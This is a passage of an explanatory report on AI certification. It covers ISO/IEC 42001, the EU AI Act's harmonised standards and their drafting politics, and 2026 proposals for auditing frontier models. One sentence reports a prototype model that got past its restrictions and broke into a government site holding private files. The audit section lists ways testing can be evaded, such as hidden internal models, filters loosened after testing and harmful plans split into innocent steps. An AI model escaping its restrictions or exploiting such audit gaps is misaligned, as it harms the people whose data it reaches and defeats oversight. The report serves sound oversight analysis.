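Critics of management-system certificates say that companies write procedures to satisfy auditors and then carry on as before. ISO/IEC 42001 is vulnerable to this because auditors come on agreed dates, read a sample of records and judge the company largely against its own promises. Companies may therefore benefit from promising less. A developer that commits to 12 tests before every release can fail an audit by skipping one, but auditors would find it much harder to fault a developer that commits only to "appropriate testing". The standard also states that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

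Defenders reply that no company can make its products reliably safe without stable processes. This is correct, and it also applies to the more technical methods. The statistical tests that TÜV AUSTRIA's partners in Linz proposed work only if somebody keeps the samples secret, labels the versions and orders a new test after an update. An auditor can check these management tasks well, and can also discover that the only engineer who understood the monitoring system has left.

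But a stable process can produce the same bad result every time. The company that ranks tenants could complete all 40 of its assessments on time, rate the harm to immigrants as "low" in each, and pass every audit. A letting agent who wants to know more should ask for the company's criteria for acceptable risk and its statement of applicability, whose version number appears on the certificate. The agent should also ask how the software ranked a few hundred real applicants with short credit histories, which the company can answer only if it has run such a test.

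## The European Union's AI Act: standards with legal effect

Companies are not legally required to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or the standards that CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are writing for the EU's AI Act. But once the European Commission has cited one of these European standards in the EU's Official Journal, it is a *harmonised standard*, and the authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

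The standards cover *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit checks, education and border control. They do not cover general-purpose models as such. Developers of those models can follow a code of practice, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by having legislators write "essential requirements" and standards committees supply the technical detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the EU's other digital laws, such as the one on data protection, took a different approach. Many of the disputes over the AI standards stem from the decision to regulate AI like these products, because a committee may be able to agree on how strong a lift cable must be but not on when hiring software is fair.

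### From request to presumption

The process begins with a formal request that names the legal requirements a standard should cover, according to the European Commission's (2026) reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and replaced it in 2025.

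A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, and do most of the work in smaller groups. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but do not write or vote on the text.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies, which are the members of CEN and CENELEC, then normally hold a formal vote. The experts who worked on the draft have no personal vote at this stage.

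The Commission next decides whether the finished standard is good enough to cite. It can hire consultants for this, but for AI it has chosen to rely on its own staff. Under their checklist, a standard must be consistent with the Act, its tests must be reproducible, and its wording must leave "no room for arbitrary choices". If the Commission refuses to cite a standard, the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications". The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content while the committee is drafting, as long as the text fits the law.

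A standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Suppose an authority doubts the quality management of a company that makes hiring software. If the company has followed no standard, it has to show how its own arrangements satisfy the Act, but if it has followed the cited standard, the authority has to prove that the arrangements fall short. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. It applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex matches each of these to particular clauses.

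After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, dataset quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment. Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, is known to have completed the process.

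The public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, opened on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. The formal approval stage closed on 11 June 2026. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published at the end of July, already called it a harmonised standard and said it "changes everything", but the standard gave no presumption of conformity until the citation took effect 11 weeks later.

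Under EN 18286, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) still decides much for itself. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 17 requires written procedures for this work, and for handling data, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. EN 18286 turns Article 17's requirements into a framework for governance, documentation and control of the system throughout its life.

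Suppose a company finds that its hiring software marks down people who have taken a career break. The company requires the software to shortlist these people at least 90% as often as equally qualified applicants without a break, then tests it, measures 93% and records the result. A competitor sets its minimum at 70% and measures 72%. As with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could find both quality systems in order, because Articles 9 and 17 contain no figure that only the first company would meet.

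An authority could still challenge the 70%. The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the presumption from EN 18286 applies to Article 17, on quality management. It does not apply to Article 9, on risk management, so the competitor would have to defend its threshold on the merits. That could change when the Commission cites a standard on risk management. Such a standard is unlikely to set a single numerical limit, because it has to cover systems as different as exam marking and border control. A rule for deriving the limit from the expected harm, like the one TÜV AUSTRIA's partners in Linz proposed, would be more realistic.

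The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but rejected it because the standard differs from the Act in its concept of "risk" and its overall objective. Under the Act, a provider cannot treat risks to its own business as the ones that matter, but it still has considerable freedom to decide how much risk to other people is acceptable.

The subject of EN 18286, quality systems, also fits awkwardly with the Commission's checklist, which favours requirements on a product's design and properties over those on a company's competence or resources. The committee had little choice, since Article 17 requires a quality system. So the first presumption of conformity under the Act covers procedures.

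### Who needs a notified body

Most providers of listed high-risk systems will check their own compliance. Under Article 43 of the Act, who carries out the assessment depends on why the law treats the system as high-risk.

| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
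| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| AI in vehicles and, since July 2026, machinery | Nobody under the AI Act; the product's own rules apply |

A notified body that assesses a biometric system, such as face recognition software, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Special rules apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. For hiring software, the provider carries out the assessment itself, even if it follows no harmonised standard. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment is limited for an initial phase because certifiers have gained their experience in product safety and the risks here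 are of a different kind. This leaves a rejected job applicant relying on the company that sold the software and on an authority that may never examine it.

If the Act's high-risk duties applied today, every provider covered by the biometrics rule would need a notified body, because the Commission has not cited the standards on accuracy, robustness and the other subjects. As the committee finishes those standards, providers will gain the right to assess themselves, so there will be fewer outside checks. This is defensible if the standards contain tests that leave little to judgement, as the checklist requires, but a poor result if they mostly call for written procedures from the provider.

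For AI inside products, the law classifies a system as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if product law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this does not properly account for risks specific to AI. Legislators decided which lifts or toys need an outside assessor by considering mechanical, electrical and similar dangers, so a product that is harmless in those respects can fall outside the high-risk category however badly its AI behaves.

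The 2026 amendments kept that structure. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, if product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards without an outside assessor, including high-risk AI in the product does not by itself make an assessor mandatory. The amendments also removed machinery from the products the Act covers directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements will apply from August 2028.

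Certifiers are preparing for the work that remains. DEKRA, a German inspection company, obtained an accreditation in March 2026, and BSI is running its biometric pilot so that it and its customers can practise. Neither step is enough to make a company a notified body under the Act, because a member state must designate it, though the state can take accreditation into account. In May, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* reported that several member states were behind schedule in designating notified bodies, and it is unclear how many have caught up.

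### Late standards and a later law

The standards were due in 2025. In February of that year about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. By the autumn it was clear that the full set would not be ready for 2 August 2026, when the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin.

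CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with measures they described as exceptional and temporary. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and address the comments in the next version. They hoped to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

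Many of the experts were unhappy. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith reports heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, which he attributes to a conflict between meeting the August deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the bodies representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

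The open enquiry is a weaker safeguard if nobody has to act on the comments before publication. For example, if a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that a robustness test left out poor lighting, the accelerated procedure would let the committee publish the standard anyway and add poor lighting to the test in the second edition. Companies could rely on the first edition in the meantime, unless the Commission noticed the gap and refused to cite that edition.

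Legislators then postponed the deadline. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later.

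The preamble to the Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards appear. This gives companies certainty and removes an incentive for industry members of the committee to stall. But the duties could begin before the standards are complete, and providers would then have to interpret the Act for themselves.

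The delay also increases the number of products that can avoid the high-risk requirements even after the new date. A high-risk system already on the market before that date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements, provided it makes no significant design changes.

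By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had cited a second standard, so providers have no presumption of conformity to rely on for the other nine subjects. CEN and CENELEC have not made clear how many of the remaining drafts will meet their end-of-year target.

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation, which gives some idea of how long the other standards will need. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after 18 December 2026 will miss the start of the duties in December 2027, and one that enters on that date will leave providers no time to apply it. Skipping the formal vote should save some time, but further problems in the Commission's review could easily use it up.

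JTC 21's standard EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request to citation. European standards take about six years to develop on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform that would cut this to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). If the Commission's averages measure roughly the same period, JTC 21 was faster than both the existing average and the new target, and it would be unfair to call it slow. The original timetable allowed only about two years, although there was no established standard to copy.

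The proposed reform would also let companies use some intermediate results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished. This would have helped AI providers, but it would also give legal weight to texts that had been through fewer checks, so it matters which results qualify. Parliament and the member states have yet to consider the proposal.

### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Smith considers it the largest and most inclusive committee ever seen in European standardisation. Critics are more concerned about who employs the experts.

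Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, examined 143 members. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that the group found 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% (23 people) came from universities, and 9% (13 people) represented civil society.

In response, the Commission cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness began in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check how many experts replied or how they described themselves.

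Both counts could be accurate. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 freelance consultants, and 45 people from universities, public bodies and charities. Someone who groups consultants with companies will report 55% corporate members. If the consultants call themselves independent on a questionnaire, the result will be 60% from outside industry. Consultants are hard to classify because their clients may be AI companies, and the complaint included a request that they name those clients.

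Corporate Europe Observatory's count uses a sample of 143 members from a committee of hundreds, so the result depends on how the organisation found them. The official platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so a count of employers has to rely on other sources. People with public profiles at large companies may be easier to trace than civil servants or doctoral students.

Neither count measures influence very well, since companies can more easily afford to send people to every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are among the main difficulties for civil society. Public money reduces the gap somewhat. Across all fields of standardisation, the EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. It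 also funds CEN and CENELEC to develop the AI standards, so the institution that reviews the standards also helps pay for drafting them.

Some of these groups are influential. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Like other businesses, small firms may want light requirements, but their interests often differ from those of the largest technology companies.

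The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who have built AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the result. This is a good reason to have companies on the committee, but it doesn't justify concealing which companies they are.

### The Ombudsman case

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry in September. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the complaint objected that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings.

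The code of conduct for JTC 21's experts goes further. If they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, they must not reveal who supplied it or that person's affiliation without consent. Such rules have a respectable purpose, since an engineer may be more willing to admit that a test favours her employer if the remark will not be attributed to her. But publishing a list of members and their employers would not stop her from speaking freely, because it would not show who said what.

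The complaint relied on two EU Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In March 2024, the court ruled for two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for copies of such standards. Euronews (2024) reports that the judges found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, despite the copyright in the texts. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same openness should apply to the people who write the standards.

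The Commission gave three main answers. It said drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard gains legal effect only once it is cited. It said releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it had to refuse. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. An AI company's engineer could not make that declaration, and the committee would lose much of its expertise.

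The first answer is a sound reading of the 2024 judgment, but it means that outsiders gain a right to the text only when it is too late to change it. The second makes sense for drafts, which standards bodies sell, but is much weaker for a list of employers, which has no obvious market value. The third would be a strong objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but members can disclose their employers and stay on the committee. The Commission could require disclosure without adopting the rest of the expert-group rules.

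Anjinho evidently thought more openness was possible. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request on 27 November 2026, six weeks after the first citation. An Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, so the Commission would probably have to use its standardisation requests and grants to obtain more disclosure from them.

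### Paying to read the law

The 2024 judgment matters to people outside the standards committees. If a company uses software that complies with EN 18286 to reject an applicant, the applicant may want to know what compliance involved. By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited, so the Commission now has to disclose it to people who ask. Before the citation, readers depended on the standards bodies for access. DIN (2026) sells its German and English edition of the draft from €149.80.

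That is a large sum for a job applicant, though not for a software company. A firm that wanted all the AI standards would have to pay several times, which would be hardest on small firms. The standards bodies are reasonably concerned about losing sales, which help to fund their work. If the standards are free to read, the bodies will need more money from governments or from the companies on their committees, and company money would make the complaint about industry influence harder to answer.

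The reform proposed in October 2026 would write the court's rules on access into legislation and create registers to help people find the standards. With a register, readers would not need to file a formal request, but it would not help anyone who wants to see the minutes.

### Whether a committee can settle fundamental rights

Critics also argue that better representation would not solve the problem, because some of the questions, such as what counts as discrimination, are about fundamental rights rather than engineering.

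For example, an employer might use software to shortlist applicants from two groups of 100 people. According to the employer's records, 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. Software that identified them perfectly would shortlist 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. To shortlist 40% of each, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first group and accept ten unqualified people from the second. Better software cannot remove this conflict between accuracy and equal shortlisting rates. People may also dispute whether the records are fair, since past discrimination can affect who gained the qualifications.

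A standards committee can specify how to calculate both gaps, how many applicants to test, and how to report the uncertainty. But choosing which gap matters, and how large it may be, is a decision about people's rights. If the committee makes that choice, private organisations are deciding a political question in closed meetings. If it leaves the choice to providers, the standard requires each provider to choose and record its reasons, and two companies can again comply with very different limits.

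Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. These instructions are compatible when a standard sets a maximum leakage current, but a committee can hardly give providers a precise limit on discrimination without taking a position on what the law permits.

The Commission replies that its review ensures an adequate level of protection and that Parliament and the member states can object to a standard. Rights organisations also take part in the drafting, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. These are real safeguards, but an objection after citation depends on someone noticing a weak clause in hundreds of pages of technical text.

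The best argument for using the committee is that, without a standard, each provider chooses its own measure of fairness in private, and authorities have to examine those choices one at a time. When the committee drafts a standard, trade unions and consumer groups can at least see the draft and argue about it. The committee would do most good by standardising the measurements and requiring providers to report the results for each group, which would let a court or a regulator set the limit. An authority could then compare the company that chose 90% with the one that chose 70%, because both would have measured the same thing.

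## Frontier models: the 2026 proposals for standards and audits

The European standards for high-risk systems do not cover general-purpose models as such, and neither UL 3115 nor ISO/IEC 42001 limits a model's capabilities. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to cause serious incidents. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got past its restrictions and broke into a section of an Australian government website that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day. During 2026, companies, non-profits and governments proposed several plans for outsiders to examine frontier models and their developers.

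### Who examines frontier models now

The established certifiers have played little part so far. A certifier needs a list of requirements to check, and there is no agreed list for frontier models. It also needs clients who gain something from the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites UL as evidence that companies will volunteer and pay for certification when people avoid products without it. People have not avoided uncertified chatbots, so developers have had little commercial reason to buy a certificate.

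The work is also unfamiliar to certifiers. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor of AI management systems needs only one year's experience with AI. A team testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs specialists in those fields too. Certifiers are showing some interest, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, one of whom works for UL Solutions, and the testing company Nemko helped found one of the new standards bodies.

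For now, developers do most of the assessment themselves. Each large developer writes a policy that names the dangers it will test for and what it will do about them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Brundage and colleagues compared such policies from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The policies fully covered information security risks such as model theft, but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. In ISO/IEC's terms, developers' tests of their own models are first-party assessments, and here the developers also choose the requirements.

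Developers also let some outsiders test their models. METR, a non-profit research organisation, is one of the best-known evaluators. Similar work is done by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI likewise credits them with "concrete improvements" to its systems. These accounts are fair evidence that outside testing changes products, but neither shows how many problems the testers missed.

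Outside testing of frontier models was voluntary when Brundage and colleagues reviewed it at the end of 2025. Most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, usually under a confidential contract written for that evaluation. They tested once, and companies often updated the system later without inviting them back. Some developers published results without naming the evaluator, so other researchers could not ask how it had run the tests.

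NIST has worked mainly on methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cites NIST's guidance on generative AI as an example of government guidelines for assessment. NIST also leads an AI consortium that includes OpenAI, and it has begun preparing "zero drafts", early texts that standards committees can develop, including one on testing and evaluating AI. This work may eventually give certifiers standards to use, but it does not include a judgment on any model.

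### Evaluation reports and certificates

An evaluation report describes what the testers did and found, while a certificate states that something meets a requirement. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an evaluator could conclude after three weeks of testing: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A reader may find this reassuring or think three weeks is far too short. To turn this conclusion into a certificate, somebody would have to decide which attacks count, how often the model may succeed, and how hard the testers must try.

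The number of attempts testers allow can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If it gets ten attempts, and they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An evaluator can report both figures, but a certifier with a 50% limit would pass the model if it allowed one attempt and fail it if it allowed ten. Neither rule is obviously right, since some attackers can make ten attempts and others will be caught after one.

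For this reason, OpenAI argues that an evaluation report should disclose the exact system tested, the tools it could use, the software that ran the test, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Such a report is more informative than a certification mark but less binding. A hair dryer that fails its immersion test cannot carry UL's mark, but a developer can usually release a model despite a worrying evaluation.

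Brundage and colleagues use *audit* to mean something that goes further than an evaluation. Auditors use secure access to non-public information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Most of the 2026 proposals are meant to supply part of what such an audit would need.

### AVERI: levels of confidence in an audit

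Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes its aim as stopping AI companies from grading their own work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, it will not carry out the audits itself.

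At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists among the donors the investor Geoff Ralston, employees of leading AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sets standards for insuring AI. AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no money, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It is therefore fairly independent of the companies it wants audited, but less so of those who would gain from audits. Two employees of the AI Underwriting Company helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did staff of METR and other evaluators.

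The paper's most useful argument is that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. It describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditors test the flagship chatbot, but the company's staff use a more powerful internal version with fewer safeguards.
- The model stays the same, but the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter after the test.
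- Each part behaves well alone, but the parts are dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries out a harmful plan through a series of innocent-looking steps.
- The public product is secure, but the stored model is not, so a thief can take a copy and run it without the safeguards.

Certifying a single product would miss most of these. Auditors who assess management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 look at the whole organisation, but they don't have to test any of its models. AVERI's framework combines the two approaches and also covers the company's computing hardware.

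Hardware matters to an audit because training a large model takes many chips and a long time. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 68 million. The missing 4 million are enough to run 5,000 chips for 33 days. They might be idle time and broken machines, or a training run that nobody told the auditors about. An auditor who had only interviewed staff and tested the released model would have no reason to ask about the missing hours.

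Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At higher levels the auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors see | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Hidden systems; abilities that take skill to draw out; staff ignoring written policy |
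| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training records, decision records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model in full, and any decision they choose to examine | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
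| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. The higher levels depend on technology that is not ready, so AAL-3 is very difficult today and AAL-4 is not yet feasible. They would like AAL-4 to be strong enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

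The levels measure how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, though they are easy to mistake for grades of safety. Auditors could in principle reach AAL-3 confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a developer advertised "an AAL-2 audit", a customer would know roughly how thorough the audit was but would still need to read its findings.

Under AVERI's proposal, auditors would compare a company with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. AVERI supplies no pass criterion itself. Auditors could choose their own tests, a real advantage over schemes in which an assessor mainly reviews the applicant's evidence. But if the company's policy is weak and the law is vague, even a very thorough audit might show only that the company had met a low standard. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, but AVERI would rely on others to write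 them.

Their rules on payment are stricter. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm. Developers could still pay for audits below AAL-3, but at AAL-3 someone else would have to pay. A separate public-interest body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would give final approval to that body's standards.

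Under the framework, companies can correct factual errors and fix problems before the results appear, and they can publish a shortened version. Fixing problems early is good for safety, but it also means that published audits will look better than what the auditors first saw. Reports would be more informative if they also listed the problems the company had fixed.

### Appia: shared criteria and reusable evidence

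The Appia Foundation is trying to supply some of the missing criteria. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June. The 13 founding members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, industrial companies such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, the certifier Nemko and the insurer Armilla AI. Anthropic was not among them. Appia has steering, general and contributor tiers of membership, but the founding announcement does not list what each member pays.

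International standards often contain requirements that an assessor cannot test as written. Appia's members plan to write specifications in two layers, one for what a system must do and the other for how an assessor should check it. Where a standard requires a developer to "manage robustness", an Appia specification could list the kinds of disturbance to test and the records to keep. If it also set a maximum failure rate, it would contain a pass criterion. It is not yet clear whether Appia's members will agree on any such figures.

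The Appia Foundation says anyone may use the specifications free of charge, though some will refer to standards that readers have to buy. It says that meeting the specifications will be "a technical result, not a legal status". Appia claims no power to regulate and has left open whether it will run a certification scheme. It also claims no special access to models, so an assessor using its criteria would have to negotiate access with each developer.

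Its most distinctive idea is that evidence should pass down the supply chain. If 500 companies build products on one language model, they can all rely on a single assessment of the model and test only what they have added. This would avoid much duplicated work and help small companies that could never persuade a large developer to let them inspect its model.

Evidence about a model can stop being relevant even if it is still correct. Suppose a developer shows that its model almost never reveals personal details from its training data, and a software company then connects the model to a clinic's patient records. The developer's result does not cover those records, but the clinic could easily think that somebody has dealt with privacy. Appia says each company stays accountable for its own role and use. Appia's specifications will have to state precisely when a customer's changes make the earlier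 evidence unusable, which is probably the hardest part of writing them.

Appia's members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. Nemko Digital, the certifier Nemko's AI business, tells potential recruits that joining early lets them shape the criteria "while they are still taking form". Standards committees normally recruit this way, but it creates a conflict of interest. Model developers will help write the tests for their own models, and a certifier will help write criteria that it may later sell assessments against. Appia's mix of members should limit this to some extent, because an insurer that pays for accidents has reason to want demanding tests. Appia planned to involve academics, governments and civil society through an advisory board, which it had not yet formed when it described the plan. Advisers can object to a weak specification, but the members decide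 what it contains.

By December 2026, Appia was operating but still had specifications to deliver, so no developer could yet cite a public record to claim it had met one.

### A standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, would be closer to a regulator. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), traces the idea in public to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier standards body led by the United States and based on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

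Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. By early December, no reliable source had reported a launch.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define what developers' voluntary promises require in practice. For instance, if three companies have each promised to test for "dangerous cyber capabilities", SAFA could specify the tests so that the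 promise requires similar work from each company.

The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to do more. A body that wrote the standards, tested models against them and depended on the developers for its existence would have an even worse conflict of interest than UL Solutions has with UL 3115, because UL Solutions has many clients.

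The reports do not name a funder for SAFA, though the three companies would presumably pay at first. They also describe no pass criterion and no right for SAFA to enter a company and inspect its models. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out".

The comparison with FINRA therefore somewhat overstates SAFA's power. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A broker who leaves FINRA generally has to stop trading with the public, whereas a developer that left SAFA could go on selling its models. The companies had wanted federal oversight, which might have closed some of this gap, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough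 support within the administration. A second Chinese account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules. The White House told the three developers to reach agreement within the industry before it would get involved.

Few people know this subject and have no stake in it, as the candidates for SAFA's senior posts show. For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden White House. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes founded and runs METR, which SAFA might have to approve as an auditor. Christiano advises CAISI, a government tester, and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Their knowledge would be valuable, and SAFA could manage their conflicts of interest by keeping them out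 of particular decisions. Some of the people considered had not been approached, so their names should not be read as a membership list.

SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but might add them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers who had no part in writing its rules.

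### State bills, a White House accord and Australia's plan

Unlike these bodies, governments can make an audit compulsory and punish a company that fails it. American states have made the most detailed attempts so far, in different ways.

California's SB 813, in the form its author introduced in 2025, would have the state recognise private bodies that certify AI developers, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence is a much bigger reward than a mark on a web page, so developers would have a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. The state would need to check the certifiers closely and withdraw recognition from bad ones. AB 1405, another Californian bill, would require AI auditors to register with the state. A register helps people find out who audited a company and complain about poor work, but it does not specify what an auditor must test.

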